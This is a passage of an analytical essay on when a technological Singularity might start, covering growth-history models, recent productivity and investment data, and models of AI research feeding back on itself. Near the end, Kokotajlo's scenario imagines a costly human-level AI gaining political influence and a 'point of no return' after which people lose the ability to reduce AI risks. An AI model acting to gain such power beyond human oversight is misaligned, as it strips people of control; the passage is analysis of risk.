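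Modis's method has a mixed record. In 2005, he fitted an S-curve to internet use in the United States and expected it to level off at about 72 percent of the population. Fisher and Severini put the figure at about 92 percent and still rising. Modis misjudged this ceiling even though a share of the population must have one, so an estimated ceiling for the whole history of technology is harder to trust.

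Modis's attempt to test the two curves, an exponential and an S-curve, against later events is more useful. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he updates his early work and calculates that an exponential would have brought milestones comparable to the earlier ones in 2008, 2015 and 2018. He sees none. On the S-curve, the next milestone comes around 2033, perhaps as a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. The test's weakness is that Modis himself judges what counts as a milestone. Someone who thinks deep learning is as important as the internet could say that the milestone of the 2010s arrived on time.

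### A Singularity that ended in 1918

Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, claims in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010) that the Singularity has already happened. He identifies it with the industrial revolution, or the long nineteenth century, and says it was over by the close of 1918. He calls this a "semi-crank pet notion", but supports it by going through the usual features of a Singularity. Technology grew exponentially and in ways even geniuses failed to foresee. Human life, society and the natural environment changed radically. Railways and telegraphs overcame ancient limits of distance, and people came to live and work in close union with machines.

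In *As Cosma Shalizi Says*, the economist Brad DeLong adopts the idea but uses different dates. He divides the transition into a first stage, from 1750 to 1870, which opened up the possibilities, and a second, from 1870 to 2010, which set the patterns that the world is likely to grow into. He and Shalizi agree about what happened, but their end dates are more than ninety years apart.

Shalizi's argument works well against anyone who defines the Singularity only by how strange and unpredictable the world becomes. By that standard, a farmer of 1750 would have found the world of 1918 as hard to foresee as people today find the world of 2100. The argument does not work against Good or Vinge, who defined the event by its cause, because no machine in 1918 could design a better machine. Even someone who agrees with Shalizi that a Singularity has already happened can still ask whether human-level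 AI would start another.

### Firms and states as artificial intelligences

One item on Shalizi's list does concern intelligence. He describes markets and modern bureaucracies as vast, inhuman systems for processing information that keep expanding and treat the people inside them as disposable. If these systems are artificial intelligences, AI has existed for two centuries. But Shalizi says they are "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence", although they never stop calculating.

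Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) go further in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, arguing that human intelligence was always a property of groups, so it is unclear what "human-level" means. In their account, every earlier intelligence explosion produced a new social unit that could think. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language let each generation build on the knowledge of the last. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let people coordinate for longer than anyone's lifetime. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy. They conclude that the system was functionally more intelligent than he was. Corporations and states likewise act in ways that no member fully controls.

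Evans and colleagues argue that AI continues this sequence because language models learn from the accumulated record of human communication. They expect the next explosion to come from billions of people working with far more numerous AI agents, and to resemble the growth of a city more than the rise of a single mind. They also see a society inside individual models. In an earlier study, they and others found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce internal debates between different points of view without being trained to. Encouraging these debates made the models more accurate on hard problems.

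This is evidence about how the models reason, but it does not show that AI progress is self-reinforcing, which an explosion would require. Evans and colleagues also waver about timing. They write that people and agents will seed the explosion, and then that it is "already here".

Their point about groups bears on the trigger view. If the relevant human level is that of a research community, a machine that matches a single person is still well short of it. But the comparison with firms creates a difficulty for the trigger view's opponents. Companies with thousands of engineers have outperformed any individual for generations, and they have used their own products to design better ones. The result was economic growth, sometimes very fast, but no runaway. Either intelligence above the level of one person is not enough for an explosion, or firms lack something that machines would have. For instance,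 a firm can't copy its best engineer overnight or redesign anyone's brain.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over this difference in 2008, in a long exchange on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson held that self-improvement is not new, because people have always used tools to make better tools, and writing, cities, science, finance and computers all improved people's ability to make further improvements. In his view, these loops of improvement run through the whole economy because different people own the parts of each loop and trade with one another. He expected AI to speed up growth, possibly by a lot, as he thought farming and industry had done, but he expected many teams to advance together and exchange what they built.

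Hanson doubted that one project could leave the rest of the world behind, and he illustrated why with an imaginary company called UberTool that asks an investor for money. The company plans to build a set of tools, use each to improve the others in private, and emerge able to beat every competitor. A sensible investor would ask why UberTool's tools would improve one another so much more than everyone else's do. Hanson saw an AI that improves itself in a basement as the same kind of project, and thought its backers should have to answer the same question.

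Yudkowsky replied that the earlier feedback loops were incomplete. Better tools helped people design things, but the human brain stayed much the same for tens of thousands of years. An AI that could rewrite its own code would improve the designer itself, then use each improvement to find the next. He thought this process would probably either stall or accelerate rapidly, because steady progress would require returns to diminish at almost exactly the right rate.

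The disagreement is about how much the unchanging human brain has limited progress. A modern engineer achieves far more than a medieval one with the same kind of brain, thanks to knowledge, equipment and colleagues. If these account for most of what people can do, AI that redesigns its own mind adds one more improvement to a long list, and Hanson is right that the feedback loop of self-improvement is old. But if the fixed brain has been the bottleneck, past growth is a poor guide to growth once that bottleneck is removed.

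AI development in the 2020s partly fits both Hanson's picture and Yudkowsky's. Companies train each new model with chips, electricity and data from the wider economy, and several companies remain at a similar level, much as Hanson expected. But when Claude speeds up AI training code, it helps produce the next model, which may then be better at the same work. People and suppliers still take part, so this is a weak form of the loop Yudkowsky described.

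### Altman's takeoff

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published the best-known recent version of the process view in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), which begins by declaring that "the takeoff has started". He admits that daily life looks much the same, so his claim rests on reasoning about what existing systems lead to.

Altman starts from the claim that AI systems are already smarter than people in many ways and make their users much more productive. He mentions scientists who report getting two or three times as much done as before. AI researchers are among those users, so current AI helps to produce later AI. He concedes that this is different from a system that updates its own code without help, and calls it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". In a second loop, revenue from useful AI funds more data centres, which run more powerful AI. Robots may later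 create a third loop if they can mine, drive, run factories and build more robots. He expects these loops to keep the rate of progress rising, while people get used to each advance and begin to ask for the next. On this view the Singularity arrives gradually, as "one smooth curve" of exponential progress that looks vertical to anyone looking ahead and flat to anyone looking back.

Parts of this argument are much better supported than others. The investment loop was clearly running when Altman wrote. The research loop was running too, but his only evidence for its strength is what scientists say about their own productivity, and people are not reliable judges of that. The robot loop depends on machines that did not exist at the time. Altman also runs a company that raises money on the expectation of rapid progress, which is a reason to look for better evidence than his word.

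Altman's two main claims are also in tension, because a smooth exponential has no point at which a takeoff could start. If the takeoff had started by June 2025 but not by June 1975, something besides the smooth curve must have begun in between. The best candidate is the research loop. On that reading, he holds a loose form of the feedback-threshold view, but he never says how strong the loop has to be.

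### An effect can still be a trigger

Mine owners paid for early steam engines because their mines kept flooding, and the engines then transformed mining and much else. Human-level AI could likewise be a product of earlier growth and still start the Singularity.

Defenders of the process view tend to allow for a large change of pace once machines do research about as well as people or better. Kurzweil explained the Singularity in 2001 by imagining a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than those of today, who would first use their abilities to become even more intelligent. This is the same argument as Good's. JD Supra's *Ray Kurzweil's New Book* reports that the 2024 book expects a "sudden explosion of knowledge" once AI matches the best human experts in every field. Altman writes that if AI lets people do ten years of research in a year,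 or in a month, the rate of progress will "obviously be quite different". Kurzweil and Altman disagree with Good and Vinge mainly about whether to call this change of pace the beginning of the Singularity or a late stage of it.

In Shalizi's account, by contrast, AI plays no part in the Singularity. Hanson also disagrees in substance with the trigger view, since he denies that one machine would improve itself faster than everything around it improves.

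### When did it start?

A process with no agreed starting date is hard to refute, because its defenders can always find an earlier beginning. The proposals in circulation have little in common:

| Writer | When the process began | Place of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | With the evolution of life | A stage due in 2029, before the Singularity |
| Hanson | With the human economy | A further speedup of growth across the economy |
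| Shalizi | In the industrial revolution; over by 1918 | None |
| Evans and colleagues | With primate groups, language and writing, in several explosions | No clear meaning |
| Altman | By June 2025 | A point on a smooth curve |

Phrases such as "the steep part of the curve" are misleading because the place where an exponential seems to bend depends only on the scale of the graph. Modis showed this in 2006 by drawing the same exponential at four different scales. The bend seemed to come at year 70 in one graph and year 7 in another. Kurzweil nevertheless wrote in 2024 that the world had entered the sharply steepening part of the exponential in the early 2020s.

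The view can be tested when its defenders commit to a rate, as some have. Kurzweil claimed in 2001 that the doubling time for computing keeps shrinking. That was a risky prediction, and his figure for 2024 counts against it. The claim that "the takeoff has started" can be tested only if its defenders say what would have looked different if it had not.

A smooth curve is weak evidence as well, because the causes of growth can change without an abrupt change in the curve. Suppose that human researchers do 100 units of AI research a year and that their output grows by 5 percent annually, while machines begin with 1 unit and double their output every year. Growth in the total rises smoothly from 6 percent in the first year to 87 percent in the eleventh. People do nearly all the research at the beginning, but machines overtake them during the eighth year, and by the end of the eleventh people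 do only about 8 percent of it. Altman could therefore be right that the curve is smooth, and Good right about what would come to drive it. Seeing the shift from people to machines would require separate records of what each contributed, not just the total.

### Readings of history and the data that could decide

Fisher and Severini think that no amount of technical knowledge will settle disputes of this kind. They ask whether human-level AI would transform society, which is a different question from when a Singularity starts but rests on many of the same assumptions. They find that the answers depend on whether intelligence can exist outside biology and whether anyone could recognise it, how far ahead people can sensibly predict technology, and whether innovation tends to speed up, hold steady or slow down. They argue that people settle these points from their reading of history and from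 metaphors about progress, and that none of the answers can be proved scientifically.

This describes the quarrel between Modis and Kurzweil well, since each chose a curve and then found it in many places. Fisher and Severini are less convincing about the third question, because they supply a way to measure it. They compare how fast bottlenecks accumulate with how fast people find the innovations that remove them. If bottlenecks grow faster, technology stagnates, and if the two keep pace, progress is steady. Each innovation makes the next easier, as the law of accelerating returns requires, only if innovations grow faster than bottlenecks.

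The evidence they cite from economists counts against that law. In a 2020 paper, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that the productivity of research halves about every thirteen years, so the world must increase its research effort by about 5.5 percent a year to keep producing ideas at a constant pace. On that estimate, past progress owes a great deal to the growing number of researchers and much less to earlier inventions making later ones easy, so it is not self-sustaining, however long it has lasted.

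This number could change if AI takes over a growing share of research. If research productivity began to rise only as machines came to match human researchers, that would favour the trigger view. An earlier rise would favour the feedback-threshold view, but to support the process view, the rise would have to appear in records from before modern AI.

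## Economic growth from prehistory to 2026

The longest records relevant to the process view are estimates of past population and economic output. Both grew far faster in the twentieth century than in the Stone Age. Some writers see one continuous acceleration in these figures, which would have led to a singularity in this century with or without AI. Others see long periods of steady growth separated by one or two jumps. On either reading, the acceleration seems to have stopped in the second half of the twentieth century, before AI had much effect on the economy.

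### The curve that reached infinity in 2026

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a formula that made world population infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, recounts that they fitted it to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. With N as the number of people and t as the year, the formula is:

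N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

This is hyperbolic growth, in which the population roughly doubles every time the number of years left before the fitted date halves. The population estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 percent. Naming a particular day was a joke, since the fitted date had a margin of error of five and a half years.

The formula was based on a more serious idea, that a larger population might be better at feeding itself because people can communicate and cooperate. Fruit flies in a bottle compete for food, so their growth slows as their numbers rise. The three researchers calculated that Napoleon could have used the formula to predict the date to within 30 years, and Charlemagne to within 300. But the same curve puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began, so it cannot describe all of the past either.

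The formula gives a population of about 205 billion for the start of 2026, but the actual figure is about 8.3 billion. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, puts the peak growth rate at 2.1 percent a year in 1968, when the formula required only 1.7 percent. By 1980 the formula required 2.1 percent, and actual growth had slowed. Population itself was still ahead of the curve in 1994, according to Willms, and fell behind soon afterwards. *End of the world in 2026?* dates population's departure from the curve to around 2000, when the gap had become easy to see. Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, dates it to 1961, when population was still growing faster than the formula required.

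### More people, more ideas

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed that this pattern arose because population growth and technological progress sped each other up. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions a year, and everyone can use each one. Before the industrial era, better farming in turn increased the population instead of people's incomes, because families grew until food was scarce again.

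Suppose technology grows at the rate gP, where P is population and g is a constant, and the number of people the land can feed is proportional to technology. Population then also grows at the rate gP, so the growth rate doubles whenever population doubles, which makes the growth hyperbolic.

Kremer's loop is probably the clearest mechanism proposed for the process view. Growth accelerates because large numbers of people share ideas, and AI could arrive late as one more invention. But growth keeps accelerating only if more food keeps leading to more people and new ideas do not become much harder to find.

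### Hanson's growth modes

In 2000, Hanson fitted the same history with a sequence of exponential periods, or growth modes, each with its own constant doubling time, instead of a single curve. The world economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years while people foraged, and roughly every thousand years once they farmed. An article quoted in Afflictor's *Are We Nearing A Dramatic Moment In Economic History?* gives his doubling time for the period since the Second World War as about 15 years.

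On these figures, farming economies grew about 250 times as fast as foraging ones, and industrial economies about 67 times as fast as farming ones. Another jump of similar size would cut the economy's doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Two jumps are too few to predict a third with confidence, but they show that growth rates can change by much more than people at the time would have thought possible.

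Kremer's smooth curve attributes faster growth to the size of the population or economy, whereas each jump between Hanson's modes needs a new cause. Human-level AI is an obvious candidate for the next one. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* notes that the two accounts also lead to different forecasts. If history is a series of modes, growth should continue more slowly than the smooth curve predicts until a new mode arrives, and may then speed up much more. Decades of steady growth followed by a sudden jump would fit the modes well, and would also fit the trigger view if human-level AI caused the jump.

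### Roodman's projection

David Roodman, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to include the accidents of history that a smooth curve leaves out. He studied gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. His series starts at $1.6 billion, which assumes 4 million people living on $400 a year each, and ends at $73.6 trillion. He assumed that the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, Y, as follows:

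growth rate = s × Y^B, plus random shocks

If B is 0, growth is exponential, and if B is 1, the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, as in Kremer's model. With any B above 0, the modeled economy becomes infinitely large in finite time. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55, which means that an economy ten times as large has a growth rate about three and a half times as high. The shocks represent events such as plagues and lucky runs of inventions, and each one affects all later growth.

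Roodman then ran the model thousands of times to produce alternative histories. In one, output went to infinity by 3000 BCE, and in others it was still finite in 5000 CE. When the runs started from the actual economy of 2019, the median date for output going to infinity was 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. That range accounts for random events and imprecision in the fitted numbers, but not for the model having the wrong form.

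Roodman's model is closer to ordinary economics than its result suggests. In standard growth models, people reinvest part of what they produce in machines and skills, while technology improves at a fixed rate that the models don't explain. In Roodman's model, people also reinvest in technology. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology as well quadruples it. The next generation can reinvest four times as much, so each input rises from 2 units to 6. Output then rises ninefold, from 4 to 36.

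Roodman thinks the model's prediction of infinite output shows that it leaves out something that becomes important at high rates of growth. When he added natural resources that the economy could use up to the model, explosive growth depleted them and output collapsed. He concludes that long-run growth is unstable, and that AI is the most plausible cause of another explosion if the historical pattern continues.

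The model also predicts some of the past badly. Roodman repeatedly fitted it to the data up to one date and checked its forecast for the next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 percent of the simulations, which suggests that the industrial revolution was a break from the earlier trend. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. On Roodman's smooth curve to 2047, output reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion in 2046. Those two points imply growth of about 8.5 percent a year in 2026, nearly three times the actual rate of roughly 3 percent.

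### How much the ancient data can support

Kremer and Roodman both depend on figures for times when nobody could count the world's population. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, investigated where such figures come from. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also examined several archaeological datasets and found very little support for a long hyperbolic trend.

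Garfinkel used population estimates up to 1700 to calculate how strongly the growth rate depended on population size. The exponent corresponding to Roodman's B was between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, so the result is consistent with exponential growth for the whole period before 1700, but Garfinkel thinks the data are too poor to establish that growth was exponential.

He accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he thinks a single transition explains this at least as well as a continuous curve does. In his view, foragers, farmers and industrial societies seem to have grown for different reasons. Human evolution may have driven much of the growth among foragers. Farmers cleared land, spread better crops and acquired draft animals, while industrial societies had fossil fuels and organised research. Some of the population growth after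 1500 came from the spread of potatoes and maize from the Americas, which could happen only once.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, disagreed in the discussion under Garfinkel's post, although he accepted that the early figures were poor. He calculated that if population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same growth rate from 10,000 BC to AD 1 would have multiplied it by about 13,000. No plausible estimate allows that much growth, so the rate must have risen. But if the figure for AD 1 is too low and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase, which is much more plausible. An error in one estimate could therefore remove most of the evidence for acceleration between the invention of farming and 1500.

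Christiano still prefers continuous acceleration. He argues that three separate exponentials require more assumptions and fit the data poorly after 1500, when the data are best. Garfinkel replies that a transition lasting several centuries need not look like a sum of exponentials, especially when new methods spread unevenly across countries.

Roodman replies to Garfinkel that testing Kremer's exact claim is too strict, because growth can reach infinity without being proportional to size, as long as B is above zero. This is true, but Roodman's estimate of 0.55 includes the industrial era, when everyone agrees that growth sped up, so it doesn't show that B was above zero before then. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration. For the process view, this means that an acceleration over the past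 few centuries is well established, but one going back ten thousand years is a guess.

### The loop that broke around 1960

Even if Kremer's loop drove growth for thousands of years, it may have stopped. Alexander, a blogger who developed this argument in conversation with Christiano and calls it very speculative, plotted how long the world economy took to double at different times in history. The doubling time fell for most of recorded history, on a line that would have reached zero in the early twenty-first century, but it stopped falling around 1960.

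Alexander attributes the change to a weaker link between wealth and population. For most of history, a richer society had more food, so it had more children and eventually more inventors. In England, this link started to weaken around 1650, possibly because technology had begun to improve faster than any population could grow. Later, people in rich countries chose to have fewer children than they could afford, and the extra wealth went into higher incomes and machines. A tractor can replace many farm labourers, but it cannot invent anything. Without a growing supply of inventors, growth continued but stopped accelerating.

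The date of the break is less certain than Alexander's title suggests. One reader objected that he had plotted the data against the number of years before 2020, and that choosing 2050 or 2100 made the recent figures fit a straight line much better. Alexander pointed to Christiano's plot of doubling time against the size of the economy, which shows the same change without needing an end date. Roodman also found that growth since 1990 has been slower than the earlier pattern predicts, which supports a slowdown but not a particular year.

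The number of researchers also kept growing after 1960. Countries sent more people to university and put a larger share of them into research, which may have kept economic growth steady while new ideas became harder to find. A country can raise that share for a long time, but not forever, because the share cannot exceed 100%.

AI could make it possible to turn wealth into more researchers again. A richer economy could build more computers and run more artificial researchers on them, and their inventions would make the economy richer still. Alexander thinks this could restore hyperbolic growth until something else became scarce, even if the machines were not much smarter than people. AI would then be both a product of earlier growth, which paid for the computers and the research, and the cause of the later acceleration.

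This argument uses the process view's history but supports much of the trigger view. If Alexander is right, the old acceleration was real but ended about half a century before recent AI arrived. A new acceleration would begin only when machines could replace researchers well and cheaply enough to make up for the missing population.

### Nordhaus's tests

If the transition were already under way in the economy, it should have left signs in national statistics. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, worked out what those signs would be and looked for them in American data. His argument depends on how easily information technology can replace other goods and other inputs to production. Software cannot replace food, and producing most goods takes labour, energy and materials as well as information.

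Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is how readily producers switch between two inputs when their relative cost changes. If the elasticity between information technology and labour is above 1, businesses spend a growing share of their budgets on the technology as it gets cheaper. The fastest-improving part of the economy then makes up more and more of the whole, so growth speeds up. If the elasticity is below 1, the technology's share of spending shrinks and the slowly improving inputs come to determine the pace of growth, so computers could improve enormously without making much difference to the economy.

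In one of Nordhaus's simulations, the workforce stays constant, the technology in capital improves by 10 percent a year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth rises slowly for decades and becomes explosive after about 70 years. Wage growth becomes explosive too, because total income grows faster than the workers' share of it shrinks.

Nordhaus applied six tests, using data that mostly ended between 2012 and 2015:

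| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily | Elasticity close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | Peak in the 1950s, about 1 percent a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital receives a rising share of income | Increase of almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but singularity about a century away |
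| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Slow fall since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital forms a rising share of all capital | Increase, mainly in intellectual property | Positive, but singularity over a century away |
| Unmeasured progress in computing raises productivity in other industries | No broad increase | Negative |

*Are we approaching the singularity?*, which summarizes the version Nordhaus published in 2021, adds slowing wage growth to the negative signs. In the discussion there, Christiano argued that slow and fast periods tend to persist. He thought the recent stagnation should delay a singularity by at least 20 to 40 years compared with Roodman's projection.

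These results count against the claim that a singularity was already visible in the American economy by the mid-2010s. They are weaker evidence about what happens next, because the projected dates depend on capital's share of income and information's share of capital continuing to rise at their past rates. Human-level AI might suddenly make it much easier to replace workers, and both shares could then rise faster. Someone who thinks human-level AI would start the singularity can therefore accept nearly all of Nordhaus's findings.

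### Productivity, investment and jobs in 2025 and 2026

Later statistics contain more signs of change, but nothing close to the 20 percent annual growth that Nordhaus uses to define a singularity. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, American growth after 2000 exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Productivity, or output per hour of work, gives optimists a better case.

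Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the claim that American productivity growth doubled in 2025. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson attributes the rise to a J-curve. Companies adopting a powerful technology first spend time and money reorganising their work, which can lower measured productivity, and benefit later, in what he calls the harvest phase. Ma also quotes Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, who notes that output in information and communication industries rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment there fell. Brown takes this as a sign that AI was contributing a lot.

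*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, offers a more mundane explanation. Many companies kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover. When they later let those workers go, output per worker rose without any improvement in technology. CSIS thinks the pattern across industries fits this explanation better.

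AI use was also probably too low in 2025 to have had a large effect on productivity. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that the share of work hours involving generative AI rose from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 5.7 percent in mid-2025. Even if people got a quarter more done in those hours, the increase in use would add only about 0.4 percent to total output. AI could have had a bigger effect in a few industries, as Brown argues, but it is unlikely to have doubled productivity growth across the economy by itself.

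Investment has changed far more. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest American technology companies invested $380 billion in capital in 2025, up from $155 billion in 2022. Forecasters expected the total to roughly double in 2026. Wachter and Wachter argue that this spending reveals what the companies expect, because they risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match it. In the paper's model, the spending implies a boom that raises productivity in the AI sector about 2.7-fold.

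This investment is strong evidence of what companies believe, but they may be wrong. It also complicates any claim that AI progress is self-sustaining. If progress depends on investment doubling each year, it can sustain itself only if AI earns that money, and much of the early spending has to come before the earnings.

Companies have adopted AI faster than they have profited from it. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, McKinsey found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. Among American businesses more broadly, the share using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to the Census Bureau.

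The effect on employment was also uneven. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported no widespread loss of jobs to AI, but found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Companies may have stopped hiring beginners for work that AI can do while keeping experienced staff. That would be an early effect of automation, but if machines had made human workers unnecessary, job losses would be much larger at every age.

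Software development shows why large gains in one task can produce small gains in output. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, published in September 2026. They found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. Besides writing code, developers have to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it. If coding takes 36 percent of the work on a release and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, the whole job becomes only about 30 percent faster. The same limit could apply to AI research, which also involves much more than writing code.

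The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows Nordhaus's six indicators over time. The lab uses several because any one could move for unrelated reasons. It warns that even signs consistent with an AI takeoff would not prove one was coming.

### Why output may change late

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues that economic growth is a poor way to date the decisive changes in AI. Faster growth would be an effect of more capable AI, and it would take time to appear because companies would first have to design products, test them, build factories and compete with established businesses. Kokotajlo compares predicting AI from economic growth to predicting the use of fossil fuels from global temperatures.

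He most wants to date the point of no return, after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He thinks it could come years before growth rises, because gaining political or military power might take less time than transforming the world economy. He gives European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, although world output still seemed to be on its old trend. Growth did not pick up strongly until about 1850.

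In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a government uses most of a country's computing power to build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, so the economy barely changes at first, but it could still influence politics. A similar AI might also be worth the cost in AI research, where one good idea can improve every later system. Human-level AI could therefore start the Singularity years before the effects appeared in growth figures.

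This argument is a reason not to reject the trigger view too early, but if the delay could be any length, the view would be untestable. Someone who thinks the Singularity began in 2026 should say roughly when output ought to respond. The delay is a weaker defense of the claim that the transition has been going on for decades, because factories and companies should have had time to adapt.

Even with better data, growth figures would also be limited evidence about cause, because they combine the effects of population, education, investment, trade and technology, and several combinations can produce the same curve. Garfinkel points out that countries today grow at very different rates, and that population size explains little of the difference. Bad political institutions can hold a country back for decades, and its growth can surge when they improve. A rise in world growth after human-level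 AI arrived might likewise come partly from other changes at the same time.

Growth could explode suddenly without a new kind of machine. In *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson points out that growth accelerates in Nordhaus's simulation even though the rate of innovation never changes. Capital improves by 10 percent every year, and output eventually explodes because capital has become nearly the whole economy. Someone who saw only the output figures might wrongly attribute the explosion to a recent invention.

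## Mathematical models of AI improving AI

Models of AI research drop Nordhaus's assumption that innovation continues at a fixed rate. In these models, innovation makes AI more capable, which in turn changes the rate of innovation. They can therefore show how strong this feedback must be to sustain an acceleration, and whether the acceleration can begin before AI reaches human level.

Cunningham and colleagues trace this approach to two earlier works. In 2017, Aghion, Jones and Jones derived conditions under which automation by AI would make economic growth accelerate or even explode. In 2023, Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy modelled progress in AI itself. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he estimated that it would take about three years to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI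 that could automate all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

Davidson called the passage from 20 to 100 percent the takeoff, though most writers use that word for what happens after machines match people. His summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, asks whether human-level AI will arrive without warning or follow AI that is nearly as capable. His model assumes that AI's abilities rise continuously with training compute, so AI that can do half the work comes before human-level AI and already helps with research. Human-level AI therefore arrives at the end of his takeoff instead of starting it.

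### How the loops add up

The model that Cunningham and colleagues published in September 2026 starts with algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train an AI system of the same ability. The computing power needed to train a system to predict text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

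Each improvement in algorithms affects the search for the next one in two ways. First, it may directly make further improvements harder to find, because researchers tend to find the easy ones first, or it may make them easier to find, because it opens up new possibilities. Second, it makes AI more capable, so AI contributes more to research. Cunningham and colleagues call the second effect the core feedback loop.

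They measure each link in a loop by an elasticity, here the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1 percent change in another. Multiplying the elasticities of all the links in a loop gives the strength of that loop, and adding the loops gives the total:

total feedback = effect of algorithms on research + (effect of algorithms on capabilities × effect of capabilities on research)

If the total is above 1, a 1 percent improvement in algorithms raises the yearly amount of improvement by more than 1 percent, so the growth rate rises and the acceleration sustains itself. If the total is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is below 1, the growth rate falls unless companies keep adding people and computers.

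Suppose, using invented numbers, that making algorithms 1 percent better directly raises the yearly amount of improvement by 0.4 percent. It also makes AI 0.5 percent more capable, and each 1 percent gain in capability raises yearly improvement by 0.8 percent. The total increase is 0.4 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.8 percent. Because this is less than 1 percent, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency cuts the growth rate by about 13 percent. If AI becomes more useful to researchers, so that each 1 percent gain in capability raises yearly improvement by 1.4 percent instead, the total becomes 1.1 percent, and each doubling raises the growth rate by about 7 percent.

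This calculation does not include human ability. The total could stay below 1 even if AI did all AI research as well and as cheaply as people. AI could also push the total above 1 while doing only part of the research.

An acceleration may be short, because elasticities change. For example, training a model might involve two processes that use equal computing power, only one of which AI can improve. Making that process 100 times as efficient would cut the total computing power needed by just under half, and improving it further would save almost nothing more. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will very likely be better at improving some parts of training than others, so they expect short accelerations of this kind. The largest gains should come where AI can easily check its results.

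The acceleration may also be narrow. The core loop requires AI to be good at finding better algorithms, not at law or nursing. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which progress speeds up in programming, mathematics and similar fields while the abilities that matter to most of the economy improve much more slowly. It is doubtful whether this would be a Singularity, at least until the progress spread, because most human affairs could continue as before.

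### Fifteen percent per point

To estimate how strong the feedback was in 2026, Cunningham and colleagues rearranged the condition into three factors that someone could in principle measure:

return to research × effect of capabilities on research effort × effect of algorithms on capabilities > 1

For capabilities they used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many AI tests into one score.

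The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which includes staff and the computers they use for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple every year, so the return is 1. At that return, 10 percent more research effort makes algorithms 10 percent more efficient in the long run.

Cunningham and colleagues infer how better algorithms affect capabilities from data on how ECI scores rise with training compute, assuming that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. Raising the score by one point then requires algorithms that are roughly 15 percent more efficient. Since the return to research is 1, a one-point gain leads to another if it makes AI research about 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this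 condition if switching models had made its research 15 percent more productive.

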